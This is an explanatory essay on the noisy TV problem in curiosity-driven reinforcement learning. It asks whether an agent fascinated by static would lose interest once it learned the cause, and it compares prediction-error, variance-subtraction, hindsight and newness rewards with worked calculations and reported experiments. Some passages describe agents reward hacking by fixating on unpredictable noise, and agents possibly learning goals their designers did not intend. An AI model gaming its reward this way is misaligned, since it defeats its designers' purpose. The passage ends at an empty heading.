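# Would a novelty-seeking agent lose interest in static once it knew what caused it?

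## What does the thought experiment ask, and what would it mean to understand static?

Artificial curiosity is a machine learning method for making a system explore. Researchers reward the system for encountering things that are new, surprising or informative, either in addition to rewarding it for finishing a task or instead of doing so. The method is useful where success is rare. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) gives the example of a robot whose only reward is at the exit of a maze. The robot learns almost nothing from wandering at random, and a second reward for exploring gives it something to learn from. The method has a well-known weakness called the noisy TV problem. Television static is unpredictable, so a system that finds the unpredictable rewarding may stop in front of an untuned set and stay there. Quartz's *Give AI curiosity and it will watch TV forever* describes this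 outcome for general readers.

The thought experiment adds one step to that problem. An agent rewarded for seeking novelty comes across a television with no station on it and finds the static fascinating. Then it learns that radio waves cause the static. Should its interest fade, and would it?

An explanation is often enough to satisfy a person's curiosity. *The Emergence of Causal Curiosity from Prior Causal Belief Networks* (2026) defines causal curiosity as the desire to understand why events occur, how mechanisms operate and what factors explain an outcome, and it cites research in which people found explanations that name a mechanism more satisfying than descriptions of a correlation. "Radio waves cause static" is a good answer for someone with that kind of curiosity, but it is much less useful to an agent whose reward depends on predicting the next picture, because the agent can't use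 it to work out which dots will be white.

"Interest" here means only that the agent keeps choosing to watch when it could do something else. Whether it feels anything is a separate question. A person's boredom is a poor guide to what the agent will do. *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, says that an imaginary AI that produces tiny titanium cubes would not experience boredom by default, and that if it did, different things would bore it. But the cube-maker has a fixed goal that doesn't involve novelty. An agent rewarded for novelty could well have something that works like boredom, and what triggers it would depend on the details of the reward.

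### Where static comes from

In analogue television, the strength of a radio wave carries the brightness of the picture, point by point. The antenna turns the wave into a tiny voltage. A tuner selects one channel, amplifiers strengthen its signal, and a circuit called a demodulator recovers a voltage that rises and falls with the brightness of the picture. In a cathode-ray set, this voltage controls a beam of electrons that sweeps the screen line by line, 25 or 30 times a second. When there is no station on the channel, the same circuits amplify whatever other voltage is present. That voltage varies at random, and the brightness of the beam varies with it, so the viewer sees flickering dots.

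Some of the leftover voltage arrives through the antenna. ITU's *Radio noise* (2015), a recommendation from the UN telecommunications agency, lists its sources as lightning, electrical machinery, power lines, engine ignition, atmospheric gases, the ground and objects in the sky. The rest comes from inside the set, where heat keeps the electrons in the circuits in random motion, which produces a small random voltage whether or not any wave arrives. The first transistor after the antenna contributes most of this internal noise. ITU's formula for the total noise of a receiving system adds a term for external noise to terms for the antenna circuit, the cable and the receiver.

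The balance between outside noise and the receiver's own noise depends on frequency. On the shortwave bands, outside noise is much stronger. *The Background Noise on the HF Amateur Bands* (2017), a leaflet from the Radio Society of Great Britain, states that the receiver's thermal noise becomes significant at about 100 MHz, in the VHF range that television also uses. Radio waves are therefore only part of the cause of static, and an agent that measured every incoming wave perfectly would still miss the thermal noise the set adds.

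About 1% of the static comes from the cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe, according to National University of Singapore's *Cosmic Microwave Background* and an article in Big Think. *Exploring the Universe*, a NASA page, calls the share "sizeable", which is hard to square with 1% unless the word is used loosely. The share must vary with the television set and the channel.

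### What the agent has, and what "novelty" might mean

An agent, in this literature, is a system that observes, acts and adjusts its behaviour to gain reward. Hou and colleagues write its total reward at each moment as a sum:

total reward = extrinsic reward + β × intrinsic reward

Extrinsic reward is for an outcome in the world, such as points in a game. Intrinsic reward comes from the agent's own state of knowledge and is weighted by the number β. The agent in the thought experiment gets no extrinsic reward for watching television, so its only reason to watch is the intrinsic reward.

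The agent's world model predicts what the agent will observe next. In front of a television, it predicts the next frame from the current frame and the agent's action. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Training shapes the policy to collect as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards usually counting for less.

"Novelty" could refer to several different intrinsic rewards, which differ for an agent watching static. The differences are easy to calculate for a small television. Its screen has eight pixels, each black or white with equal odds, and no pixel depends on its neighbours or on any earlier frame. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible frames, all equally likely.

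Surprise is how far an observation departs from the world model's prediction. In bits, it is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to what then happened. A frame with a probability of 1 in 256 carries 8 bits of surprise. Entropy is the average uncertainty of an outcome, H = −Σ p log₂ p, and it is also 8 bits here because every frame is equally likely. A model with exactly the right probabilities will therefore still register 8 bits of surprise on every frame. Many programs instead measure surprise as the squared difference between the predicted picture and the real one. If black is 0 and white is 1, the model's best prediction is mid-grey everywhere, so its squared error also stays constant, at 0.25 per pixel on every frame.

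Newness is how rarely the agent has met an observation before, whether or not it was predictable. On the eight-pixel screen, an agent needs on average about 1,570 frames to see all 256 pictures, which takes 52 seconds at 30 frames a second. After that it has seen everything the screen can show, but every frame still surprises it by 8 bits. A full-sized screen has so many possible frames that an exact repeat will practically never occur, so newness depends on how the agent compares them. If it compares them pixel by pixel, every frame is new, but if it treats all static as the same thing, the static stops being new almost immediately.

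Information gain is how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how the world works. Suppose the agent gives a probability of one half to the theory that the little screen's pixels are random, and one half to the theory that the right half of the screen always mirrors the left. The first frame is not a mirror image, as will happen 15 times in 16 if the pixels are random, so the agent rules out the mirror theory. It had given this frame a probability of ½ × 1/256 = 1/512, so the surprise is 9 bits. In this case, information gain as Hou and colleagues define it amounts to the surprise before the update minus the surprise the same frame would cause after it, which is 9 − 8 = 1 bit. For every later frame, the gain is 8 − 8 = 0 bits.

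The one bit was reducible (epistemic) uncertainty, which more data removes, and the other eight were irreducible (aleatoric). Hou and colleagues describe an observation as a predictable part plus a noise term unrelated to how the environment works, and static is nearly all noise. An agent that cares only about the reducible part can lose interest in static without learning what causes it. In Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), for instance, the agent is bored by what it can already predict and by what looks likely to stay unpredictable.

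### Three things the agent might have learned

"It learns that radio waves cause the static" can describe at least three states of knowledge. *Causality in the human niche* (2025), a paper on what machine learning can take from human causal reasoning, distinguishes uncertainty about the world's present state, its future state and its causal workings. On a literal reading, the agent in the thought experiment learns only about the causal workings.

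An agent that knows only what kind of thing causes static, in this case radio waves, still cannot predict any frame. On the eight-pixel screen, it remains uncertain about all 8 bits of each frame.

The lesson may even make the agent less sure of what it will see. Before its first frame, the agent with two theories has about 6.8 bits of uncertainty, because it thinks there is an even chance that half the screen copies the other half. Learning that radio noise drives every pixel separately raises its uncertainty to 8 bits. But its actual surprise falls from an average of about 8.7 bits to 8, because it no longer gives extra probability to frames with matching halves. The lesson therefore reduces surprise by 0.7 bits on the first frame and by almost nothing on later ones, because the agent would have learned the same thing from a frame or two.

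Real static has some structure that a knowledgeable agent could find. According to RSGB's leaflet, local sources of interference, such as the power supplies in household electronics, usually have characteristic sounds that a listener can easily tell from the background. ITU defines radio noise as something "apparently not conveying information", but adds in a note that noise may reveal the nature and location of its source. An agent that has just heard about radio waves could learn a good deal by turning the antenna and switching off the appliances one by one.

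That is roughly what Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson did at Bell Labs in 1964. Their very sensitive receiver picked up a persistent noise, and they hunted down every source they knew of, even cleaning out pigeon droppings. The noise that remained was the cosmic microwave background. They knew from the start that radio waves were involved, and knowing this made them more interested. But they were interested in how strong the noise was and which direction it came from. They had no reason to care about its exact value from one instant to the next, which is what sets the dots on a screen.

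**Reading the source** means that the agent measures the incoming waves in time to predict the frame they will produce. The picture follows the wave almost at once, so either the agent must be extremely fast or something must delay the picture.

Suppose the agent's antenna gives it an advance reading of all eight pixels, and the reading is wrong for one pixel in ten. The uncertainty left in each pixel is

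−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.469 bits,

and eight of them make about 3.75 bits. The reading has removed a little over half of the original 8. If the agent simply trusts it, it will predict the whole frame correctly 43% of the time (0.9⁸), where before it had one chance in 256. A perfect advance reading leaves no bits at all, and the static becomes as predictable as a film the agent has already seen.

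The errors represent real limits on what the agent can measure. Its receiver has thermal noise of its own and cannot pick up the thermal noise inside the television. To reduce the errors to zero, the agent would have to tap the voltage inside the television on its way to the screen, and it would then hardly be measuring radio waves.

The word "irreducible" is also somewhat hard to apply in this case. Hou and colleagues define irreducible uncertainty as what remains even with infinite data. Infinitely many frames would leave all 8 bits in place, but one cheap antenna removes more than 4 of them. Whether static counts as irreducible therefore depends on which instruments the agent has, and an agent that learns where the static comes from also learns which instrument to look for.

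**Controlling the source.** An agent with a transmitter strong enough to drown out everything else can set the waves and so choose the frame. If it decides on a chequerboard, it gets one, and it has no uncertainty about the frame once it has decided.

Control in this sense means choosing what happens, not just triggering it. Hou and colleagues distinguish a television that is already on from one that the agent switches on with a remote control. If pressing the button brings up a random picture, the agent has caused the picture without choosing it, and all 8 bits of uncertainty remain. An imperfect transmitter gives the agent partial control. If it gets one pixel in ten wrong, 3.75 bits of uncertainty remain in each frame, and about 4.25 of the 8 bits the agent sends get through. It is debatable whether the result is still static, because the screen now carries whatever the agent chose to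 put there, and that falls outside ITU's definition of noise.

### Static from a computer

In a fourth case, which fits none of these descriptions neatly, the dots come from a pseudo-random generator, a program that calculates a long, random-looking sequence from a starting number called the seed. Static in a simulated environment is usually of this kind, because a computer has to draw it.

If the seed is 16 bits long, there are 65,536 possible seeds. A thousand frames of truly random static on the eight-pixel screen would carry 8,000 bits, but a thousand frames from the generator carry at most 16 bits in total, because the seed determines every dot. An agent that knew the program could try all the seeds against the first few frames, find the one that fits and predict everything that follows. In principle, then, nearly all of this static is reducible.

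With a 128-bit seed, the whole broadcast in theory holds no more uncertainty than 16 frames of true noise, however long it runs. But no computer could try all 2¹²⁸ seeds, and a good generator is designed to offer no shortcut, so each new frame still brings 8 bits of surprise for any agent that could exist. Once the agent is given the seed, that figure drops to zero. Knowing the kind of cause, that a generator draws the dots, doesn't help the agent predict them until it has the seed. Without the seed, the agent also has no sure way to tell this static from true noise, so in practice it can only judge that a screen is unpredictable given its data, sensors and computing power.

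### Reward and behaviour

All these figures describe what the world model can predict, and one can use them to calculate whether the intrinsic reward for watching falls. Whether the agent stops seeking the static is a separate question that can have a different answer.

The reward is computed from the agent's current world model, while the policy comes from past training. An agent that spent a long time getting its highest rewards in front of a television will have a policy that seeks out televisions. If it is then given perfect advance knowledge of every frame, its surprise falls to zero at once, but its policy changes only if training continues and the agent has a chance to learn that watching is no longer rewarded. If training has already ended, the agent may keep watching static that it can predict exactly.

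Training may also have produced an agent that wants something other than what its designers intended. *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that rewarding curious-looking behaviour is compatible with many different goals, so the trainer cannot be sure which one the system has learned. An agent in front of a screen might have learned to seek surprise, or it might have learned to seek flicker. Being able to predict the flicker would matter only to the agent that seeks surprise.

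An agent can also leave the static while it is still rewarding. If the agent knows only the kind of cause, it still receives a reward of 8 bits per frame, but it will leave the television if its policy leads it to something with a higher reward.

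## Does an agent rewarded for surprise lose interest?

Learning that radio waves cause the static does not make such an agent lose interest, at least if its designers pay it for surprise in the simplest way. It loses interest only when it can predict the dots. The simplest way is to set the reward equal to the world model's prediction error, an idea that Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, trace to a 1991 paper by Schmidhuber. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, write the reward as

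r = −log p(φ(x′) | x, a)

where x is what the agent observes now, a is its action and x′ is what it observes next. The symbol φ stands for a network that turns an observation into a shorter description, called its features, and p is the probability that the world model gave to that description beforehand. If φ leaves the picture as it is and the logarithm has base 2, r is the surprise in bits. In their programs Burda and colleagues used the squared error ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖² instead, where f(x, a) is the model's single best prediction.

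### One training step

Suppose the eight-pixel television has been showing a mostly dark picture, and the world model has learned to predict 0.1 for every pixel, where 0 is black and 1 is white. Then the station goes off the air.

The agent chooses to keep watching, and the next frame has four white pixels and four black ones. Each white pixel adds 0.9² = 0.81 to the squared error and each black one adds 0.1² = 0.01, so the agent receives a reward of 3.28. The training program then moves the world model's predictions towards this frame, say by a tenth of the distance, so they become 0.19 for the pixels that were white and 0.09 for the rest. It also changes the policy so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. The policy change therefore leads the agent towards prediction errors, while the world model's training reduces them.

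If the same frame came again, it would earn only 2.66, and after enough repetitions it would earn nothing, which is why the agent gets bored with a recording. But the next frame of static is new, and its expected reward is 3.06. Over many frames the predictions drift towards mid-grey, and the reward stops falling near 8 × 0.25 = 2.

The same thing happens in bits. If the true probabilities of the frames are p and the model's are q, then

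expected reward = H(p) + D(p‖q).

H(p) is the entropy of the next frame. D(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is zero when they match. A model that gives each pixel a 10% chance of being white averages 13.9 bits of surprise per frame, of which 8 are entropy and 5.9 come from the model's errors. Training removes the 5.9 bits of error, but an agent with a perfect world model still receives a reward of 8 bits per frame for as long as it watches. Burda and colleagues conclude that such an agent will seek out whatever has the highest entropy.

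Learning only what kind of process causes the static can lower D but not H(p), so at most it brings the reward down to 8 bits a little sooner.

Reading the source, by contrast, changes the entropy term. An antenna that misreads one pixel in ten lowers it to 3.75 bits, and a perfect antenna lowers it to zero. The reward for watching need not drop at once, though. It fades as the world model learns through training how the antenna's readings relate to the dots.

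Static can hold the agent's interest without being truly random. Burda and colleagues note that a poor learning algorithm, too simple a world model or missing information about the environment can have the same effect as randomness. An agent is missing information if it has no antenna, or if it watches pseudo-random static without knowing the seed.

### The noisy TV experiment

Burda and colleagues had trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari games, and had not seen this problem in the games. So they built a case to show it, using a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms. The agent starts in the room farthest from the goal and can move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. Its only extrinsic reward is 1, for reaching the goal. Agents with only this reward never found the goal. When Burda and colleagues added the prediction-error reward,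 agents typically learned to reach the goal every time.

They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. They tried two kinds of features. Random features come from a network that keeps the random weights it started with. Inverse-dynamics features come from a network that learns to tell, from two successive observations, which action the agent took in between, so they tend to keep what the agent can affect and drop the rest. (In the games, Burda and colleagues had also tried raw pixels, which did badly everywhere, and features from an autoencoder, which were somewhat unstable.)

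The television drastically slowed learning with both kinds of features, but some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently when run for long enough. The trap therefore seems easier to escape than the formula suggests, though these agents also had an extrinsic reward drawing them away from the screen. Burda and colleagues plotted how much of that reward the agents collected, which is only an indirect measure of their interest in the television.

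An agent that uses inverse-dynamics features may ignore a television that is already on and that it can't affect, because those features can learn to leave out the static. The agent doesn't need to learn anything about radio waves for this to happen. If it has a remote control, pressing the button makes the picture depend on its action, so the features include the picture again.

Bhaskara and Wang ran a cleaner test in 2026, with no goal. Their grid has 30 × 30 cells, and each cell shows 200 black or white pixels. Each cell in the left half shows the same picture on every visit, while each cell in the right half shows fresh static. The agent starts on the static side of the border. Within the first few thousand of 35,000 steps, the prediction-error agent stopped visiting the left half. Its average error on the left-half pictures ended at 7.11, while an agent that moved at random got down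 to 2.35. Predicting mid-grey for all 200 pixels gives an error of √200 × 0.5 ≈ 7.07, so the prediction-error agent had learned essentially nothing about the pictures it could have learned.

*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) classifies this behaviour as reward hacking, which means collecting reward in a way that defeats its purpose. The designers reward prediction error because they assume it will shrink as the agent learns, but in front of the television it never does. As one remedy, the paper considers rewarding changes in the error instead of the error itself. The agent would then gain reward by turning towards the screen, lose about as much by looking away, and earn little by continuing to watch.

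### Subtracting the expected error

An agent could also learn how wrong it is going to be. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, gave the world model two outputs for each pixel: a predicted value and a predicted variance, which is the squared error the model expects to make. The reward is the average over all pixels of

(actual value − predicted value)² − η × predicted variance,

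where η sets how much of the expected error to subtract. The variance output needs training of its own, since otherwise the network could predict any number it liked. For each pixel, training minimises

squared error / (2 × variance) + (λ/2) × log(variance).

A higher predicted variance makes the first term smaller and the second larger. With λ = 1, the sum is lowest when the predicted variance equals the average squared error.

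On the small television, the predicted value settles at 0.5 and the predicted variance at 0.25. The squared error is also 0.25, whichever colour the pixel takes. With η = 1, the reward is therefore zero on every frame, so the agent has no reason to stay, even though it still can't predict any pixel's colour and knows nothing about radio waves.

With other settings, the agent is penalized for watching static it has learned well. For their tests on video games, Mavor-Parker and colleagues set η to 2 and allowed negative rewards. Their formula then gives each pixel of well-learned static a reward of 0.25 − 2 × 0.25 = −0.25. An agent with these settings would do better facing a blank wall than watching static on a television.

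Knowing the kind of cause could help an aleatoric mapping agent lose interest. If the agent could learn from a statement that radio noise drives every pixel separately, it could immediately set its predicted variance to 0.25, without watching more frames to find that out. The agents that Mavor-Parker and colleagues built could not learn from statements, and learned the variance from experience.

The first test involved no actions. A network saw a handwritten 0 or 1 and had to predict the next image, which was identical after a 0 and a random digit from 2 to 9 after a 1. A network rewarded for plain squared error kept receiving much more reward for the random digits. The network that subtracted its variance estimate from the error eventually received the same reward for both.

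They then tested agents in grid worlds with four or six rooms, where one otherwise useless action filled about half of the next observation with random numbers. Without that noise, the aleatoric mapping agent and the plain prediction-error agent visited similar numbers of new states. The noise greatly reduced the plain agent's exploration but left the aleatoric mapping agent's almost unchanged.

In *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, an added action replaced the next frame with a random photograph. The comparison in these games included one agent that used inverse-dynamics features and another that used random network distillation, which rewards newness. Both did better than the aleatoric mapping agent without the noise but worse with it.

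The game *Bank Heist* has built-in randomness that can trap a novelty-seeking agent. The player drives a getaway car through a maze, and each time the car leaves and returns, the banks reappear in random places. An agent with inverse-dynamics features kept leaving and returning while dropping dynamite, which explodes at unpredictable moments. Its score went up because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but it covered less and less of the maze. With the variance subtracted, the agent covered more of the maze and scored worse.

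### Explaining the frame after it arrives

*Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) takes a different approach, which it illustrates with a bet on a hidden die. You bet on a six and lose. You couldn't have predicted the loss, but you can now work out that the die showed a number from one to five, which explains why you lost. You don't need to place more bets to understand the game. Someone who didn't know the rules couldn't have worked this out, and might learn something from playing again.

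To turn this into a reward, they use a structural causal model, which is a description of how each quantity results from its causes. Here it comes down to one equation:

x′ = f(x, a, z)

The next observation x′ is fully determined by the current observation x, the action a and a hidden variable z, which holds everything that could not be foreseen. Any random environment can be written in this form, with z independent of x and a.

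The agent knows neither f nor z, so it learns both. After each step, a network called the generator takes x, a and x′ and outputs a value for z. A second network, the reconstructor, predicts x′ from x, a and that z. The reward combines the reconstruction error with a penalty for any information that z shares with x and a. Without the penalty, the generator could copy x′ into z. The reconstruction would then be perfect everywhere, all reward would vanish and the agent would stop exploring before it had learned anything.

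On the eight-pixel television, z holds eight bits, one for each pixel, and f puts them on the screen, so the reconstruction error is zero. The generator has copied the whole frame into z. The penalty is meant to prevent this shortcut, but here it is also zero, because a frame of static is unrelated to the frame before it, and a copy of it shares no information with x or a. The reward for watching therefore drops to zero.

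Now suppose that one pixel strictly alternates between on and off while the other seven show static. If z copied all eight, it would share one bit with the previous frame, and the agent would receive reward for that bit. The networks can remove this reward only by leaving the blinking pixel out of z and learning its rule in f. That rule is the part worth learning, and the agent earns reward until the networks have learned it.

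Jarrett and colleagues prove that, with a suitable weighting of the two parts, the reward is never less than D(p‖q), the part of surprise that comes from the model's mistakes. They also prove that the reward reaches zero once the networks have learned everything they can, so the 8 bits of entropy no longer keep it high.

This comes closer to "the cause is now known" than anything in the prediction-error reward. The variable z corresponds to the incoming wave, and f to the television's circuits. The agent can find a cause that accounts for every dot in a frame, but only once the frame is on the screen, and it is just as uncertain about the next frame as before. In the terms of the thought experiment, the agent knows the kind of cause in detail, because it has a mechanism, but it has no advance reading of the wave.

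The agent also doesn't know that the cause is radio. If every bit of z were flipped and f flipped them all back, the frames would be the same, and the reward wouldn't favour either version. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that the learned model need not match the true one. Their agent can lose interest as soon as it has a workable causal account of the static, even if that account doesn't match the physical cause.

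An advance reading from the antenna would shrink z. If the reading is wrong for one pixel in ten, z records only which pixels were wrong, which takes 3.75 bits on average instead of 8. With a perfect reading, z records nothing. The reward is zero in all these cases, so it no longer tracks how well the agent can predict. The table gives the expected reward per pixel once each agent has learned all it can from the static.

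| Reward | Knows the kind of cause | Reading wrong for 1 pixel in 10 | Perfect reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared prediction error | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Aleatoric mapping agent, η = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Aleatoric mapping agent, η = 2 | −0.25 | −0.09 | 0 |
| Curiosity in Hindsight | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With η = 2, learning to read the source makes the static more attractive, since there is less expected error to subtract.

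Jarrett and colleagues added hindsight to BYOL-Explore, an agent rewarded for its errors in predicting learned features of future frames. They tested both versions without extrinsic reward in a small maze, where the agent had to get past four blocks and a marker behind each recorded its progress. When nothing was random, both versions reached all four markers. When the blocks moved at random, BYOL-Explore rarely got beyond the first two, while the version with hindsight explored the whole maze. Random pixels over a quarter of the frames gave a similar result, although the hindsight agent took slightly longer to adapt.

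The biggest difference came in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player finds keys and gets through a long series of rooms. Jarrett and colleagues made the game random with "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the one it chose. With no extrinsic reward, BYOL-Explore made no progress, while the hindsight agent found most of the rooms. Without sticky actions, the two did equally well. Hindsight also helped in the large majority of the ten hardest Atari games for exploration, but this test used only one run per game.

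They also report much higher scores for hindsight in *Bank Heist*. This result is hard to interpret because they use score as a stand-in for exploration, and Mavor-Parker and colleagues had found that a trapped agent could score well in this game because it was trapped.

Jarrett and colleagues also tested what z captures by adding a strip of random grey patches along the bottom of a game's frames. A network given only past frames and the action predicted the game well but not the strip. When z was added, it predicted both well. A network given only z and the action reconstructed the strip well but the game badly. So z had mostly captured the noise, leaving the world model to predict the game, as intended. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, they found that some predictable information leaked into z, though the penalty kept most of it out.

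### When the agent holds the remote control

Noise that the agent can switch on is harder to escape than noise that comes from one place, because the agent can switch it on anywhere. In the small maze, Jarrett and colleagues made random pixels appear whenever the agent chose to do nothing. BYOL-Explore immediately began repeating that action endlessly. The hindsight agent explored as well as it had without noise. Its reconstructor receives the action as an input, so it can learn that doing nothing produces noise, and z then accounts for the particular pixels.

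Aleatoric mapping agents can in principle cope with this noise too, by predicting a high variance for the button that causes it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues had good results with exactly this kind of noise, but Hou and colleagues later had much worse ones in a task called MountainCar, where they added a control that froze the car and returned random observations. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many each agent reached. The aleatoric mapping agent reached 33.0% of the bins without the noise and 13.2% with it. Even without the noise, it had the lowest coverage of the seven methods, so its poor results may be partly because the method or its settings suited the task badly.

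In the six-room grid world, Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that λ needed careful tuning, and they chose a value that performed well both with and without noise. A designer who doesn't know what kind of noise the agent will meet can't tune λ this way.

A further weakness is that an agent can subtract only the variance it has already learned to predict, and until then static is rewarded like any other surprise. When Hou and colleagues repeated the handwritten-digit test, the reward took about 400 steps to reach zero. Until then, the rewards for random and predictable digits differed enough to draw an agent towards the random ones for a while. An aleatoric mapping agent would therefore find static interesting at first and lose interest later, which is closer to how the thought experiment begins than ignoring static from the start would be.

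### When the agent mistakes structure for noise

Both repairs can also make the agent give up too early. Suppose the right half of the static always mirrors the left. An aleatoric mapping agent treats each pixel separately, predicts grey with a variance of 0.25, and gets no reward. The hindsight agent can copy the whole frame into z without penalty, because the mirror pattern lies within a single frame and doesn't depend on the previous one, so it gets no reward for discovering the pattern either. If an agent were instead rewarded for surprise in bits, and its world model could represent the pattern, its reward would fall from 8 bits to 4 as it learned the rule.

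Static from a pseudo-random generator with a 16-bit seed is a harder case. A neural network that can't work out the seed will make the same errors on this static as on true noise, and a learned variance will count those errors as noise.

Bhaskara and Wang discuss this problem for their own method, which is closely related to the aleatoric mapping agent. A second network, the critic, estimates how much error will remain once the world model has finished learning, and the agent earns reward only for error above that level. On their grid, the critic's estimate for the static cells was within 5% of the true value by step 400. The agent spent 71% of its last 5,000 steps among the learnable pictures and ended with an error of 1.86, a lower error than random movement produced. They point out that the critic's estimate also includes error that a better model could have removed. They consider this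 an efficient use of a limited network, because the agent concentrates on what it can learn in practice. Jarrett and colleagues similarly favour hindsight because it can absorb whatever a weak world model fails to capture.

That is a good argument if the agent's abilities are fixed. But an agent that might later get an antenna or a larger network would be giving up on something it could one day predict, and it may not find out. If the critic's estimate is too low, the agent keeps earning reward from the static and returning to it, and the extra visits correct the estimate. If the estimate is too high, the agent stays away and collects no evidence that would lower it, unless similar places supply some.

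Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee that it separates noise from ignorance cleanly, and that its predicted variances are less reliable in unfamiliar surroundings, where an exploring agent is supposed to go. An agent can also miss something worth knowing when its predicted variance is correct. Penzias and Wilson cared about the strength of the noise they measured, and the strength of a noise signal is its variance. An aleatoric mapping agent would have learned that variance, subtracted it from its prediction error, and received no reward for investigating why it was so high.

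## Does an agent rewarded for newness or for control lose interest?

Learning what causes the static does little to end the interest of an agent rewarded for newness. An agent rewarded for control gets no reward from static it can only watch, but it may become interested once it learns that radio waves drive the dots, because it might then find a way to change them.

### Counting frames

The simplest way to reward newness is to count how often each frame has appeared. Each time the agent sees a frame, it adds one to that frame's count, N, and receives a bonus of 1/√N. The bonus is 1 for the first sighting, 0.5 for the fourth and 0.1 for the hundredth. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) also mentions a bonus of 1/N, which falls faster.

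The eight-pixel television has 256 possible frames, so each frame's count grows slowly. The 1/√N bonus falls to a tenth only after about 25,600 frames, or 14 minutes at 30 frames a second. The bonus for a blank wall falls that far in 100 frames, or just over three seconds. With 100 pixels there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible frames, and the bonus would stay at 1 until the first repeat, which would take about 1.5 million years of watching on average.

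The formula has no term for causes or predictions. An agent with a perfect antenna knows which frame is coming, but when the frame arrives, the agent adds one to the same count as it would without the antenna. A 90-minute film with 162,000 different frames would earn the full bonus throughout its first showing, even if the agent had worked out every frame beforehand.

Some kinds of knowledge even prolong the agent's interest. If its observations include the antenna reading as well as the frame, an antenna that sometimes misreads a pixel raises the number of possible observations from 256 to 65,536. A transmitter, however, lets the agent always choose the frame it has seen least, so it sees all 256 possible frames after 256 showings instead of about 1,570.

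### When all static counts as one thing

If the agent labels each frame as, for example, "static" or "film", the bonus for static drops to a tenth within 100 frames, however many pixels the screen has. Learning about radio waves could give the agent such a label, since "picture made by radio noise" covers all the frames. But a blurry camera that turns static into an even grey would have the same effect, even if the agent had no idea of the cause. An agent that knows the cause can also keep counting pixel by pixel rather than by label.

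For large screens, Burda and colleagues describe pseudo-counts, which come from a model of how probable each observation is. A frame the agent has never seen can then have a count above zero if it resembles earlier ones. Let ρ be the probability the model gives a frame just before seeing it, and ρ′ the probability it would give the same frame just afterwards. For very improbable frames, the pseudo-count is about

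ρ / (ρ′ − ρ).

Suppose the model records only how often each pixel is white. After n frames of static, seeing another frame raises the probability the model assigns to each pixel's colour in that frame by a factor of about 1 + 1/n. On a 100-pixel screen, the model therefore rates the 10,000th frame about 1% more probable after seeing it, which gives a pseudo-count of 100 and a bonus of 0.1. The agent has lost most of its interest after five and a half minutes, even though no frame has repeated.

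Knowing what kind of cause the static has could matter to this agent. If the agent could write into its model, as a settled fact, that each pixel is white half the time, a new frame would not change the model. ρ′ would then equal ρ, so the pseudo-count would be infinite and the bonus would be zero from the start. Knowing the cause would not affect a plain count, but a pseudo-count depends on what the probability model still has to learn, and a fact about the cause can leave it with nothing to learn.

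### Random network distillation

Random network distillation replaces the tally with two neural networks. The target network has random weights that never change and turns each frame into a list of numbers. The predictor network receives the same frame and outputs its own list. The reward is the squared difference between the two lists. After each frame, the training program adjusts the predictor to make that difference smaller, so a frame that resembles many earlier ones produces little reward.

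Burda and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on zeros mixed with one other digit, and varied the number of examples of the other digit. The more examples there were, the smaller the error on new images of that digit.

"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" argues that its method should avoid the noisy TV problem, because the predictor has to learn a fixed function of the frame already on the screen rather than guess the next frame. The predictor could in principle learn that function completely. The reward for static would then be zero, although the agent would be no better at predicting the next frame.

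How long this takes depends on how much the predictor's training on one frame helps with the next. If the target network multiplies each of the eight pixels by a fixed random weight and adds up the results, a predictor of the same form can learn all eight weights from eight well-chosen frames. The reward is then zero for all 256 frames, including those the agent has never seen. If the target instead gives every frame an unrelated number, the predictor has to learn each frame separately, just as a count keeps a separate tally for each. On a 100-pixel screen, the agent with the simple target could lose interest after a few seconds, while the agent with the unrelated numbers never would. Real networks fall somewhere between the two.

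Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design*, analyse this dependence for idealised, very wide networks. They find that the reward depends on both the predictor and the target network. For each pattern of variation among the training inputs, the remaining error is the product of how badly the predictor learns that pattern and how much the target varies along it. If either is small, the reward can be very low even for things the agent has never met. When they trained the networks on points around a ring, the empty middle also received a low reward, although it was far from all the data. Burda and colleagues had concluded from their experiment with digits that ordinary training did not overgeneralise in this way.

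As a remedy, Jeong and colleagues replace the target network with cosine waves. The bandwidth, α, controls how quickly the target's output changes from one input to another. The correlation between outputs for two inputs a distance d apart is exp(−d²/2α²). Two random frames on a 100-pixel screen differ in about 50 pixels, so d² is about 50. With α = 20, the correlation is 0.94, and the predictor can soon guess most of the target's output for a new frame of static. With α = 1, the correlation is practically zero, and every frame stays new. On such a screen, the designer's choice of α could determine whether the agent loses interest.

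The method works well in many environments, and the 2026 paper *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* still treats it as a strong way to explore. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, with no extrinsic reward, Burda and colleagues' agents consistently found more than half of the first level's rooms. They also showed something like boredom. They scored points by interacting with objects but had no incentive to continue once this became repetitive.

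An agent rewarded for newness can lose interest almost at once if its inputs vary little. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) describes an attempt to use random network distillation as a safety signal, based on 44 readings from an agent's body sensors. The predictor network learned to match the target network so quickly that the signal became nearly constant and gave no useful warning.

### Newness in front of noise

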